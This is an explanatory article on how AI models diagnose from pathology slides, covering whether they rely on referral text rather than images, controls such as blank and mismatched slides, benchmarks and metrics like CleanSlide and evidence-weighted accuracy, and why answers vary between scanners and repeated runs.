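Using the prior is sound medical practice, and the reading model does it too. If only 2% of a group of patients had the cancer, the same cluster of cells would mean a 14% chance of cancer instead of 77%. A pathologist who ignored that difference would diagnose cancer in many healthy people. So a model can legitimately use the referral to improve its answers. It becomes a problem when the model relies on the prior alone, because a laboratory can learn which disease is most common without a scanner.

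The scoring may also have contributed. A model that is told the organ already has part of the answer, and a scorer who gives partial credit might reward the model for repeating that part.

Aubreville and colleagues' animal pilot suggests that a large jump in score after being given the organ and clinical details is a sign of weak tissue reading. The organ and the animal's details multiplied ChatGPT's score by five but added only about 3 points to the pathologist's. The pathologist's score was already high and had much less room to improve. But someone who reads tissue well can also usually recognise the organ from the scan, so its name adds little.

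### The missing control

A blank-image control tests whether a model is reading the image or guessing from the text. The researchers give the model the same text with a blank image, or with no image, and score the answers as usual. The last column of the table shows what would happen in the invented laboratory. The reading model's score would drop by 17 points because it has to fall back on the prior, while the guessing model's score would stay the same.

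Белоусова mentions no control that replaced the scans with blank images. Running one for both models on all 200 samples, in the two modes with text, would have taken only 800 extra questions. If the models had still scored about 40% with the organ, the clinical details and a blank image, almost all of the 43% would have come from guessing based on the text. A score of 10% would have meant that the scans added about 33 percentage points.

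Image-only mode can't replace this control because it removes the text and keeps the image. Its low score also doesn't prove that the scans were useless in the other modes, because a model may need the organ's name to interpret a scan.

De Luca, Menna and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Performance of Multimodal Artificial Intelligence in Differentiating Ocular Surface Squamous Neoplasia*, tested ChatGPT-4o on 90 growths on the surface of the eye, 40 of them cancerous or precancerous and 50 benign. The images were clinical photographs and, where available, eye scans, so the task differed from reading tissue slides. The model answered once from a written case description, once from the images and once from both, a design the Gemotest researchers could also have used.

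It sorted the growths correctly into the two groups in 60.0% of cases from the text, 70.0% from the images and 78.9% from both. Always answering "benign" would have scored 55.6%, so the text alone helped little. The text also included experts' descriptions of the eye scans, so the text-only score reflected more than the prior and, if anything, the comparison understates what the images contributed.

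The researchers didn't keep the answers in a form that let them match each growth across the three conditions, so they made no statistical comparison. The totals still allow a partial comparison with McNemar's test, where a statistic above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Adding images to the text raised the number of correct answers by 17. The model was wrong about only 19 growths when it had both, so at most 19 answers can have changed from right to wrong and at most 36 from wrong to right. The statistic is therefore at least 17² / 55, or 5.3, so the images made a significant difference. Adding text to the images raised the number by only 8, and the statistic could be anywhere from 1.4 to 8, so that difference may not be significant.

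### Models that answered the same without the slide

Many models built specifically for pathology do much worse on this control. In *Contamination, Prior, or Evidence?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tried it on 17 models with 129 lymph node slides from CAMELYON16, a public collection from women with breast cancer. They asked each model the same question, whether the cancer had spread, while showing it a blank image, the whole slide, or the region that human annotators had marked as the lesion.

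A model that reads the slide should improve from one condition to the next, but most of the 17 models gave identical answers in all three. The 17 included models that take in whole slides, models trained to reason before answering, and agents that examine a slide in several steps. The condition with the marked region is the most informative. A model that overlooks a tiny deposit of cancer in an enormous slide may have searched badly, but marking the deposit rules out that explanation. With 129 slides, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of up to about 9 points, so the test could have missed small gains, although identical answers are stronger evidence of no gain than similar percentages would be.

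The same paper introduces CleanSlide, a much larger test with 148,654 four-option questions about 9,985 slides. The slides come from The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive of tumour samples, and cover 32 cancer types. The training and test portions share no patients or hospitals. This matters because many models have trained on slides from the same archive. One popular training set includes 92.3% of the cases in a test on which developers often report results.

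The team also used a language model to remove clues from the wording. It rewrote 12,534 questions that revealed the answer, such as one that asked for the grade of a lung tumour "showing moderate differentiation". It also rewrote 25,496 questions in which the correct option was longer than the rest.

Even after this cleaning, a language model that saw no images answered 41% of the questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. If it guessed at random whenever it couldn't determine the answer, it determined the answer to about 21% of them. Pathologists who reviewed a sample of questions from older tests judged that the text alone was enough for only about 10%. Both results can be true, because a model can beat random guessing by picking the kind of option that is usually right, even when the text doesn't determine the answer.

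Zhang and colleagues kept the questions that the language model could answer, on the grounds that doctors also combine prior probabilities with what they see. They report a blank-image score next to each model's accuracy instead. They also combine the two numbers in a measure called evidence-weighted accuracy, or EWA:

EWA = A × max(0, (A − B) / (1 − B))

A is accuracy with the slide, and B is accuracy with a blank image. The fraction is the share of blank-image errors that the slide removes. Multiplying by A prevents an inaccurate model from scoring well just because it was even worse without the slide. The team calculates EWA on 13,717 harder test questions. Three general-purpose models had got these questions wrong by majority or plurality vote when they saw only the text.

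SlideChat, a model that answers questions about whole slides, scored 44.72% with the slide and 41.01% without it. Adding the slide therefore reduced its errors by (0.4472 − 0.4101) / (1 − 0.4101), or 6.3%. Multiplying this by its score with the slide, 0.4472, gives an EWA of 2.81%.

| Model | With the slide | Blank image | EWA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedVLM-R1 | 27.39% | 27.94% | 0.00% |
| Patho-R1 | 41.67% | 39.75% | 1.33% |
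| WSI-LLaVA | 46.62% | 43.44% | 2.62% |
| SlideChat | 44.72% | 41.01% | 2.81% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22.06% | 3.06% | 4.32% |
| SlideChat, retrained on CleanSlide | 62.70% | 56.12% | 9.40% |
| PairSlide, the team's own model | 67.35% | 57.76% | 15.29% |

Qwen3-VL-8B has the highest EWA of any previously published model in the comparison, but that figure is misleading. It was one of the three models whose wrong answers were used to choose which questions stayed in the harder set. Its blank-image score was therefore bound to be very low, which makes the gain from the slide look large.

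Retraining SlideChat raised its score by 18 points when it was given the slide and by 15 points when it was given a blank image, so most of the improvement did not depend on seeing the tissue.

PairSlide does better, though the paper's abstract slightly overstates the result by describing the EWA of 15.29% as a gain from image evidence. Seeing the slide raised accuracy by 9.6 points.

### Training on pairs of slides

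PairSlide's advantage comes from a training method based on another test of whether a model reads the slide. The researchers find two patients with the same type of cancer, treated at the same hospital, whose reports differ on one finding, such as whether the tumour has necrosis (dead tissue). They then ask the model the same question about both slides. The prior and the hospital's staining habits are the same for both, so only the tissue can justify different answers.

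The usual way to train on preferences shows a model one slide with a right and a wrong answer and makes the right one more likely. A model can satisfy that training by learning which answer is commoner. The new method, Pair-DPO, keeps the answer fixed and compares the slides. Let r(answer | slide) be how much training has raised the log-probability of an answer on a slide. If slide A has necrosis and slide B doesn't, the quantity to minimise is

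L = ½ log(1 + e^−[r(present | A) − r(present | B)]) + ½ log(1 + e^−[r(absent | B) − r(absent | A)])

If the model learns only that necrosis is common in this cancer, it raises the score for "present" equally on both slides. The differences in brackets then stay at zero, and L stays at log 2, or about 0.69. The model can lower L only by responding to something that differs between the slides.

The method helped, but the trained model still reacted weakly to the tissue. When it gave different answers for the two slides, the difference was in the right direction 65.5% of the time, compared with 59.1% before this stage of training and 50% by chance. Switching between slides that were supposed to show opposite findings moved only about 5 percentage points of probability from one answer to another, on average. That is very little, even though a perfect reader wouldn't change its answer for every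 pair, because a report describes the whole specimen and the necrosis may lie outside the slice on the slide.

It is also unclear how much the pairs contributed to the higher EWA. An equal amount of ordinary training gave an EWA of 12.55%, and the two margins of error overlap considerably.

### When the prior is about the test

A model's prior may come from medicine or from the habits of the people who wrote the test. *What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a case of this. On 1,227 multiple-choice questions from an older test, SlideChat scored 74.82% with the right slide and 74.41% with no slide. A slide from the wrong patient made no measurable difference either.

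The language model that SlideChat was built on scored 43.52% on the same questions without slides, barely above the 40.7% from always choosing the most common letter. So about 31 points came from patterns that SlideChat learned while training on similar questions. When the researchers replaced the correct option with "none of the above", SlideChat scored lower than it would have by always choosing the most common letter. Its score wouldn't have dropped that far if it had been relying on knowledge of which diseases are common. A second model, WSI-LLaVA, lost a few points without the slide, so it wasn't ignoring the slides completely.

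The paper proposes minimum controls, several of which would suit the Gemotest test: a text-only run, a run with mismatched slides, and the score for always giving the most frequent answer. The controls that alter the answer options apply only to multiple-choice tests. RT doesn't say whether the Gemotest models chose from a list, but a comparison with written reports suggests that they answered freely. If so, they had no answer options to take clues from, which makes SlideChat's kind of shortcut less likely, but they could still easily have guessed from the organ and the complaint.

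*Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a wrong slide can be a better control than a blank one. The study tested eight models on the same questions with the right image, a blank image and an unrelated image. PathGen-LLaVA scored 62.6% with the right image and 51.4% with a blank one, an apparent gain of 11 points. But it scored 57.4% with a wrong image from the same part of the test. Any picture of tissue seems to have improved its answers, and the correct one added only about 5 points more.

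Qwen2-VL-7B showed the same problem in an extreme form. It scored 48.6% with the right image, 34.2% with a wrong one and 9.0% with a blank one, which is far below random guessing. It probably failed to give usable answers to many questions when the image was blank. A researcher who used only blank images as a control would have concluded that the right image raised the score by about 40 points instead of 14. If Leiman's team repeats its test, it should therefore use both wrong and blank images as controls.

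### The organ's name against more pictures

CaseScope, a set of test cases from another group led by researchers named Zhang, comes closest to the Gemotest comparison because it measures the effect of withholding where the sample came from. It has 436 cases from a hospital's teaching library and 800 from published atlases. Each case has two to eight photographs of the important areas instead of a whole slide, usually running from low to high magnification, so the size of the slide or a poor choice of where to look can't explain a model's failure.

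Zhang and colleagues tested 28 open models, which anyone can download, and four proprietary ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. For the main diagnostic question, each model had to choose among ten diseases. The researchers repeated it ten times with the options in different positions and gave credit only if the model was right every time, which removes most lucky guesses. Under this rule, the best open model scored 17.9% on the teaching cases.

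When they then removed the one-line note naming the part of the body, 25 of the 28 open models did worse, by up to 9.4 points. Removing every photograph except the one at the highest magnification usually had a smaller and less consistent effect. The change ranged from a loss of 7.1 points to a gain of 2.1, and the loss was significant for only six models.

The atlas cases complicate this result. Among cases with at least three photographs, removing the body site lowered scores on the atlas cases by an average of 2.9 points and removing the extra photographs lowered them by 2.2, so the two were almost equally useful. On the teaching cases, the drops were 4.7 and 1.0 points. How much the organ's name helps depends on the collection, and the Gemotest samples could resemble either collection or neither. The comparison also keeps one photograph in each case, so it measures the value of extra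 photographs and can't show how a model would do without any.

The choice of model made a larger difference than any of these changes. When models had to name the disease themselves, open models gave the exact diagnosis in 2.1% to 30.0% of the teaching cases, and proprietary models in 30.3% to 60.6%. Nearly all these cases included the body site. Without knowing which models the Gemotest researchers used, it is hard to tell whether 30% agreement when the organ was named was poor or about what to expect.

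CaseScope also suggests that the scan itself can only show so much, since the routine stain settles the diagnosis in fewer than half of its teaching cases. In 221 cases the stain suggests the answer but doctors usually confirm it with further tests, and in 21 those tests are essential. Open models got 33.0% right when the stain was enough and 25.8% when it was only suggestive. When the tissue can't settle the diagnosis, a good doctor also relies more on the patient's age, symptoms and history.

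### What the strongest models gain from the images

The evidence for guessing comes mainly from open models, many of them small. Proprietary models clearly use the images. The next table gives results from the July and November papers by the Sichuan University researchers who developed CaseScope. In the private-atlas questions, a model had to choose one of four diagnoses. In the CaseScope questions, it had to judge whether statements about the tissue were true.

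| Model and test | Text only | With images | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, five public tests | 46.9% | 68.1% | 21.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, five public tests | 53.5% | 76.0% | 22.5 |
| GPT-5.4, diagnosis questions from a private atlas | 30.8% | 70.0% | 39.2 |
| Gemini-3-Pro, diagnosis questions from a private atlas | 36.7% | 79.2% | 42.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, CaseScope teaching cases | 63.7% | 83.2% | 19.5 |
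| Claude Sonnet 5.5, CaseScope teaching cases | 83.0% | 93.2% | 10.2 |

The strongest evidence comes from the private atlas, because its images weren't public and the models are unlikely to have memorised them. Without images, both models scored only modestly above the 25% expected by chance. GPT-5.4 helped write the questions, which might have favoured it, but Gemini-3-Pro gained more. Although there were only 120 diagnosis questions, gains of around 40 points are far too large to be luck.

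For comparison, images raised the open models' scores on the CaseScope statements by a median of 3.4 points. One open model, Qwen3.5-9B, gained 16.3 points, so an open model can use the images well. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gained 10.2 points, but it had little room to improve because it had already judged 83% of the statements correctly from the text.

The advantage was smaller on CaseScope's atlas cases, where the proprietary models gained 5 points on average and Claude Haiku 5.5 gained nothing. The statements in those cases came from figure captions, and the text alone was often enough to judge them. The researchers didn't repeat the body-site experiment with the proprietary models, so it is unknown how much those models depend on the organ's name, although a laboratory would probably try them first.

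One result from the July paper supports the reading explanation for at least part of the Gemotest rise. On four-option questions from the private atlas about the type of tissue or organ, GPT-5.4 got only 53.3% right with the image and Gemini-3-Pro 68.3%. A model that often fails to recognise the organ would benefit a great deal from being told what it is, even if it then read the rest of the tissue competently.

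Pathology training, however, doesn't reliably make a model rely more on the image. In the same paper, Zhang and colleagues compared Patho-R1-7B with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the general model it was built from. Across the five public tests, the specialist model scored 8.4 points higher with images and 9.4 points higher without them. It had learned a lot of pathology, but seeing the images raised its score by 1 point less than it raised the general model's. Two of the four specialist models did better in this comparison on the paper's own questions, which the team had filtered to make the image more important.

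If the Gemotest researchers used an open pathology model, guessing could plausibly explain most of the rise in agreement from 8% to 43%. If they used a recent proprietary model, the scans probably contributed a good deal once the model was given the organ's name. The 8% fits both cases, because even strong models seem to be weak at recognising unlabelled organs.

### When the referral is wrong

A model that relies on context will also follow bad context. A clerk may enter the wrong organ, or a doctor who is sure that a patient has cancer may write a referral that barely mentions other possibilities. In the invented laboratory, suppose such a referral raises the model's initial estimate of the chance of cancer from 30% to 90%. The tissue shows no cluster of abnormal cells, which is evidence against cancer. But Bayes' rule now compares 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for cancer with 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for the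 benign condition, so cancer still comes out twice as likely. The model reaches the wrong answer because the referral overstated the chance of cancer, even though it read the tissue and applied the rule correctly.

A model that barely uses the image is even more vulnerable to incorrect text, because the tissue can't correct its errors. SlideChat's accuracy didn't measurably change when it was given another patient's slide, so there is little reason to expect the right slide to correct an error caused by the wrong text.

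None of the experiments above gave a model a false referral. The closest evidence is from the October probes, in which Zhang and colleagues reworded questions without changing their meaning. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, but 8% to 23% of the answers changed, depending on the model. In another model, Qwen3-VL, adding one line that assigned it a persona significantly changed accuracy. Neither change added medical information, so a sentence that adds a lot of it, such as "known breast cancer, please confirm spread", would probably have at least as much influence.

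To measure the risk that a model takes its diagnosis from the referral rather than the scan, a laboratory could swap referrals between patients whose samples come from the same organ. If the diagnosis changes to match the new referral, the model is relying on the text. Swapping the organ's name as well would show whether the model detects that the tissue doesn't match, as a pathologist would.

The same dependence weakens one safeguard Leiman recommended, which was to compare the AI's conclusion with the clinical picture. If the model has already used the referral, its answer will tend to fit that picture whether or not the tissue supports that answer. A doctor who treats the fit as independent confirmation counts the referral twice. Running the model both with and without the referral would help, since a diagnosis that appears only with the referral needs a closer look at the slide.

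## Why the same sample can get different answers on different scanners

Leiman said that answers could change with the scanner, but the press reports don't make clear why. The scanners may have produced images different enough to change the diagnosis. Or the answers may have varied because the researchers queried the model several times, since a generative model can answer differently about the same file. These problems have different remedies, so a laboratory needs to know which one it has.

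### What changes between two scans of one slide

A scanner shines light through the slide, and a lens focuses it on a sensor that records colour. Lamps and sensors differ, and each manufacturer's software adjusts the colours, so the same pink can come out more orange on one device and more purple on another. In *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, Chai, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared this effect with differences in staining. They sent neighbouring slices of 14 tumours to 30 British hospital laboratories for staining, then scanned the slides on three devices. When they plotted the dye colours in squares sampled from the scans, the points grouped mostly by scanner, not by laboratory.

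Focus also matters, because only a thin layer of the slide is sharp at once, and a scanner focused at the wrong height blurs the fine texture of the nuclei. In *Scanner-Induced Domain Shifts Undermine the Robustness of Pathology Foundation Models*, Thiringer, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) kept blurry squares in their test scans because, for some slides, the number they would have discarded depended heavily on the scanner.

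Pixel size also differs. At 40-fold magnification, the three scanners in *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) recorded one pixel for every 0.22, 0.25 and 0.26 microns of tissue. A nucleus 8 microns wide spans 36 pixels on the first and 31 on the last. Unless software rescales the images, the model receives a nucleus that looks 18% wider from the first scanner than from the last. Finally, scanners compress their files by discarding detail that people barely notice, and the discarded detail varies between scanners.

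### How a model comes to rely on such traces

A pathology foundation model is trained on many tissue scans and then adapted to particular tasks. It converts each small square of a scan into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and similar squares should get similar lists. A simpler model, the classifier, then learns to turn embeddings into diagnoses.

The embedding can capture the colour of the dye as easily as the shape of the cells. Suppose most of the cancers in the training data came from a hospital whose scans look slightly purple. Purple then predicts cancer, so the classifier will learn to use it. It will do well on more scans from the same hospitals but may fail on scans from elsewhere. The review *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* describes this pattern as a major obstacle for the field.

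de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025), in *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, measured how strongly ten models encode the hospital. They took 2,000 squares of tissue covering five cancer types and five medical centres. For each square they found the 50 others with the most similar embeddings, its neighbours, and calculated

R = (neighbours with the same cancer type) / (neighbours from the same centre)

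A value above 1 means that cancer type affects the embeddings more than the centre does. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2. Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, and a simple classifier using its embeddings identified the centre correctly 99.3% of the time but the cancer type only 83%.

The centre also affected the classifier's mistakes. For breast and colon cancers, which had data from all five centres, the team checked where the neighbours that misled the classifier came from. If the centre made no difference, a fifth of them would come from the same centre as the misclassified square. For Phikon-v2, more than 95% of the closest ones did.

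Scanners alone can't explain these figures. The slides came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, which digitised them in a centralised programme, according to *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026). Much of the signature therefore probably came from how each hospital cut and stained its tissue. Some of it may also reflect biological differences between the hospitals' patients.

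In a larger follow-up, *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*, Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on tissue from 34 centres and found similar weaknesses in all of them. BIFOLD, the Berlin research institute behind much of the work, reports that the hospital a sample came from could be identified from the embeddings with 88–98% accuracy. In one case, a classifier confidently called a clearly malignant square normal because it had learned to associate that square's hospital with healthy tissue.

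Thiringer and colleagues isolated the scanner's effect by scanning the same 384 breast cancer slides on five devices. They tested 14 models that produce embeddings, and added classifiers that predicted the tumour's grade and three proteins relevant to treatment. As a control, two devices were the same scanner model. Embeddings from those two were nearly identical, so most of the differences between embeddings from the other devices must have come from the scanners' design and not from rescanning the slides.

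For most tasks, the classifiers ranked patients about equally well on every scanner, but the labels they assigned were less stable. In a hypothetical example, a classifier gives four tumours a 40%, 48%, 55% and 70% chance of being high-grade on one scanner, and each figure is 8 points lower on another. The ranking is unchanged, but the third tumour falls from 55% to 47%, so a laboratory that calls everything above 50% high-grade would call it low-grade on the second scanner. Across the real models and tasks, agreement between the five scanners' labels (kappa) ranged from about 0.4 to 0.85.

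### The same file can get different answers

Classifiers of this kind normally give the same output whenever they process the same file. A chatbot usually doesn't, because it builds its answer by drawing each word, or part of a word, at random from a list of candidates. A setting called temperature, T, controls how much chance matters:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the model's score for candidate i, and pᵢ is the probability of drawing it. Suppose that at a temperature of 1 a model answers "adenocarcinoma" 55% of the time and "adenoma" 45%. Two runs on the same scan would then disagree 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5% of the time. At a temperature of 0.1, the share of "adenocarcinoma" answers would rise to 88% and disagreement would fall to 21%. At 0, the model always picks the highest-scoring candidate.

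The effect can be large with tissue images. In *Logit-Level Uncertainty Quantification in Vision-Language Models for Histopathology Image Analysis* (2026), the consistency score of one model, VILA-M3, fell from 0.999 at a temperature of 0 to 0.223 at a temperature of 1.

Setting the temperature to 0 helps, but it doesn't guarantee identical answers. Computers round their results, so a busy server that adds the same numbers in a different order can get a slightly different total. *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI That De-identification Systems and Their Gold Standards* (2026) reports variation between identical requests at a temperature of 0, and one of the models it tested, Claude Opus 4.8, did not accept the setting. According to *M-GATE* (2026), the remaining variation affects the few questions on which a model gives two answers nearly equal probability. In pathology, these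 presumably include many of the difficult slides.

People who use chatbots through a website often can't change the temperature. In *Diagnostic performance of multimodal large language models in detecting pulp stones*, a study of dental X-rays, ChatGPT gave the same answer in every repetition for 62.5% of the images, and Gemini for 37.5%. If the Gemotest models were that unstable, many samples would have received different answers on three scanners even if the scans had been identical. Software that picks patches at random would add more variation.

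### Telling the two causes apart

The test requires several scans of each slide and several runs on each scan. Each run should use the same instructions in a fresh session, so that the model can't copy its earlier answer. The researchers then compare the share of answer pairs that differ within a single scan with the share that differ between scans of the same slide. If the scanner has no effect, the two rates should be about equal.

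The next table shows invented results for four slides, each scanned on three devices, with four runs per scan. The scanner columns show how many of the four runs returned "cancer"; the others returned "benign".

| Slide | Scanner A | Scanner B | Scanner C | Disagreement within scans | Disagreement between scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 56% | 54% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0% | 67% |
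| 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 17% | 50% |
| All | | | | 18% | 43% |

For slide 2, scanner A has three "cancer" answers and one "benign", so 3 of its 6 possible pairs of answers disagree. Scanner B adds 4 of 6 and scanner C 3 of 6, for a total of 10 of 18 pairs within scans, or 56%. Between scans, 26 of 48 pairs disagree, or 54%. The model's answers for this slide vary about as much within a scan as between scans, so there is no sign that the scanner matters.

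On slide 3, by contrast, the model always gives the same diagnosis for the same file, but its diagnosis changes to "benign" on scanner C. If the four "benign" answers were spread randomly among the twelve runs, all four would fall on one scanner in only 3 of 495 possible arrangements, or 0.6%. On slide 4, answers vary both between scanners and between runs on the same file. Across all four slides, runs on the same file disagree 18% of the time, and using a different scanner adds about 25 percentage points.

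A researcher who ran each scan only once would probably misjudge slide 2. Two runs, one picked at random from each scanner, would conflict 81% of the time, and the scanners would appear to be the cause. RT does not report whether the Gemotest researchers repeated their runs, so Leiman's remark could describe either kind of slide.

With 67 slides, three scanners and four runs, the full test would require only 804 answers from each model. Scanning some slides twice on the same device could also show whether a model changes its answer after any small shift in focus. If it does, buying identical scanners wouldn't help. Free-text answers would need a rule for what counts as the same diagnosis.

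Repeated runs are also useful in daily work. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, which used written descriptions of gum disease, Claude assigned the wrong stage in 7 of the 12 cases where its three answers split two to one, but in only 7 of the 92 where all three agreed. A split is therefore a good reason to call a doctor, though unanimous answers can still be wrong. Taking the majority answer wouldn't resolve the disagreement between scanners on slide 3, because the majority changes with the scanner.

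### A grading tool that held steady

The study by Muhammad Ali and colleagues is the best evidence here that the choice of scanner doesn't have to matter much. They collected 339 prostate biopsy slides from 185 patients at a hospital in Erbil, in Iraq's Kurdistan region, and scanned every slide on three scanners: a Hamamatsu, a Leica and a compact, low-cost Grundium. Three AI models then graded the scans. One was made for grading prostate cancer, and the other two each combined a foundation model (UNI or Virchow2) with a classifier. The developers had trained all three for this task on 51,247 Swedish and Norwegian slides.

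The models assigned a Gleason score, which describes how far the cancer's glands have lost their normal structure, and converted it to an ISUP grade from 1 to 5. Agreement between scanners on the ISUP grade, including benign samples, averaged 0.956 on weighted kappa for the specialised model, 0.929 for Virchow2 and 0.905 for UNI. Most slides received the same grade on all three scanners, and most of the rest differed by one step. The paper's abstract gives agreement as above 0.90 for all models and scanner pairs, but on the more detailed Gleason score Virchow2 averaged 0.899 and UNI 0.872.

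The study's version of weighted kappa penalizes a one-step difference on the six-level scale from benign to grade 5 only 1/25 as much as the largest possible difference. A shift from benign to grade 1 gets the same penalty as a shift from grade 2 to grade 3, although only the first changes whether the patient is diagnosed with cancer.

The models also agreed with pathologists about as well as pathologists agreed with each other, with average agreement of 0.801 and 0.799 respectively. That comparison used only 59 slides, and the 95% intervals were about 0.61 to 0.90 for the AI and 0.64 to 0.91 for the pathologists. The near-identical averages are encouraging, but a comparison this small could easily miss a moderate difference.

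### Why open-ended diagnosis may be less stable

Thiringer and colleagues also tested UNI and found that its embeddings differed a great deal between scanners. The two results are compatible because a well-trained classifier can learn to ignore the parts of an embedding that reflect the device. Thiringer's team had 825 breast cancer slides, while the prostate classifiers were trained on about 60 times that number. The prostate classifiers also worked at one pixel per micron, about four times coarser than the scans, which would have removed many differences in sharpness and compression.

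Grading tools probably also vary less between scanners because their answers lie on a scale. Suppose a tool calculates a value such as 2.4 and rounds it to the nearest grade. If a scanner adds 0.2 to every value and the values are evenly spread, about one slide in five moves up one grade, and the rest stay the same. Open-ended diagnosis has no such scale. A model that isn't told the organ must first identify it, and if a small change in colour shifts its guess from stomach to oesophagus, the whole list of possible diseases changes. Randomness in generating text adds further variation.

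This explanation is plausible, but a narrow task alone isn't enough to make a tool work well across scanners. Aubreville (2021), in *Quantifying the Scanner-Induced Domain Gap in Mitosis Detection*, studied tools that only find dividing cells in breast tumours. Their F1 score, which combines the share of dividing cells found with the share of detections that are correct, averaged 0.683 when the training and test images came from the same scanner, but 0.325 when the training images came from a single different scanner. Finding dividing cells depends on fine detail, and a tool trained on one scanner's images can't learn what varies between devices.

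General-purpose multimodal models may be better than pathology models at matching tissue across slides and hospitals. In *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, a September 2026 paper from a different group than the one behind CaseScope, Zhang, Li and Zhang gave 17 models a matching task. Each model received a square of tissue and had to choose the more similar of two others, so guessing would score 50%. The correct choice showed the same type of tissue but came from another slide or hospital. The wrong one showed different tissue from the same slide or hospital, so its colours were often more similar.

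On one set of breast cancer slides, Virchow2 scored 73.5% when all three squares came from one slide and 46% when the correct match came from another slide. GPT-5 Nano, a small general model, scored 57% on the second version. The gap between general and pathology models was widest on lung tissue from different hospitals, where Qwen3.5 scored 59%, the best pathology model 44% and the worst 18%. The 18% score is so far below chance that it means the model was systematically matching the hospital instead of the tissue.

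The general models did better, but often still didn't score well. On another set of breast cancer slides, the best of them scored only 46%, and on a third set the two kinds of model scored almost the same. The comparison also favoured the general models, because they were instructed to ignore staining and scanning differences, while the pathology models had no classifier to filter those out. With a minimal instruction, Gemini 3 Flash still scored 67% on a lymph node test where the best pathology model scored 64%.

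The study tested matching tissue across hospitals, but not whether a diagnosis stays the same across scanners. Still, it suggests that if the Gemotest models were general chatbots, random variation between runs is at least as plausible a cause of differing answers as the scanners.

### Remedies and their limits

The oldest remedy is colour normalisation, in which software estimates the colours of the two dyes in a scan and shifts them towards a standard. It can't restore focus or detail lost to compression, and it may remove colour differences that matter for the diagnosis. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that performance still dropped between centres when Kömen and colleagues combined normalisation with a correction of the embeddings.

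Varied training data works better, at least for some models. Chai and colleagues trained seven classifiers for 14 tumour types on slides stained at one hospital, and all seven did significantly worse on slides from many hospitals. Adding just 121 slides, mostly stained elsewhere, to the training set significantly improved four of them. But the added slides all came from one type of scanner, so the experiment showed a remedy for staining differences, not scanner differences.

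Developers can also retrain the foundation model itself. The method in *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* uses one set of tissues stained in 13 ways and scanned on seven devices. Training pulls together the embeddings of the same spot under different conditions and pushes those of other spots away. The team measured the result with Kömen and colleagues' version of the robustness index:

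RI = SO / (SO + OS)

SO is the number of neighbours with the same disease class from another centre, and OS is the number with a different class from the same centre. The seven models scored between 0.47 and 0.86 on the index before retraining and between 0.84 and 0.91 afterwards. The team also used this index to decide when to stop training, which probably inflated the later scores slightly. But the models also got better at finding the same spot in scans from devices left out of training, and their success rates rose from 75–98% to over 99%.

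A laboratory can't apply this method to a proprietary chatbot because it has no access to the model's internal settings. It can still test the chatbot on each of its scanners, as it should any other AI model. Thiringer and colleagues' control suggests that two scanners of the same model will usually behave alike, though Virchow's embeddings separated even those. If a tool reports probabilities, the laboratory may need a different cut-off for each scanner.

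The number of test slides limits how much reassurance such a check can give. If none of n slides changes its diagnosis between two scanners, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above 5% therefore takes 60 unchanged slides, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes 300. The laboratory would also have to repeat the check whenever the scanner's software or the AI model changes.

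## How other AI systems compare with pathologists

Leiman's conclusion that it is too early to trust AI fully with diagnosis is based on two models, which RT doesn't name. AI systems differ widely in how they learn and what they can answer, and scores in recent tests on tissue images ranged from 3% to 99%. Much of that range comes from differences between the tests, because some asked a far easier question than others.

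### Three kinds of system

General multimodal models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, learn from huge collections of text and images, a small part of which is pathology. A user can show them a picture of any tissue and ask any question about it.

Some pathology models also answer in text, but they learn from tissue scans paired with doctors' reports. They usually have a foundation model that turns the scan into numbers and a language model that turns those numbers into words. They can answer many questions, though mainly about the kinds of tissue and disease in their training data.

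Other tools do a single job, such as finding invasive cancer or grading it. Their developers train them on slides where the answer is known, and the tools output a flag or a grade. Such a tool would do very badly in the Gemotest test because it can't name gastritis or a benign mole, but it could still be very good at its own job. Many of these tools now contain a pathology foundation model, so the difference is more in the question they are built to answer than in the technology.

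### Six general models and one yes-or-no question

Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Research*, gave six general models 58 images of breast tissue, 26 malignant and 32 benign. Each model had to label each image malignant or benign and give a confidence score from 0 to 100. In March 2026, the team submitted every image five times, in separate sessions, through the models' ordinary web versions.

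Single answers were right 69.4% of the time on average, but accuracy varied widely. Always answering "benign" would have been right 55.2% of the time. The table uses each model's majority answer over the five runs.

| Model | Cancers recognised, of 26 | Benign images recognised, of 32 | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26 | 32 | 100% |
| ChatGPT 5.3 | 26 | 22 | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26 | 11 | 64% |
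| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 | 25 | 55% |
| Grok 4.2 | 26 | 0 | 45% |

The sixth model, Claude Opus 4.6, was right in 67.6% of single runs. Grok found every cancer only because its majority answer was "malignant" for all 58 images. If the Gemotest researchers had picked two models from this list, their result would have depended heavily on which two they chose.

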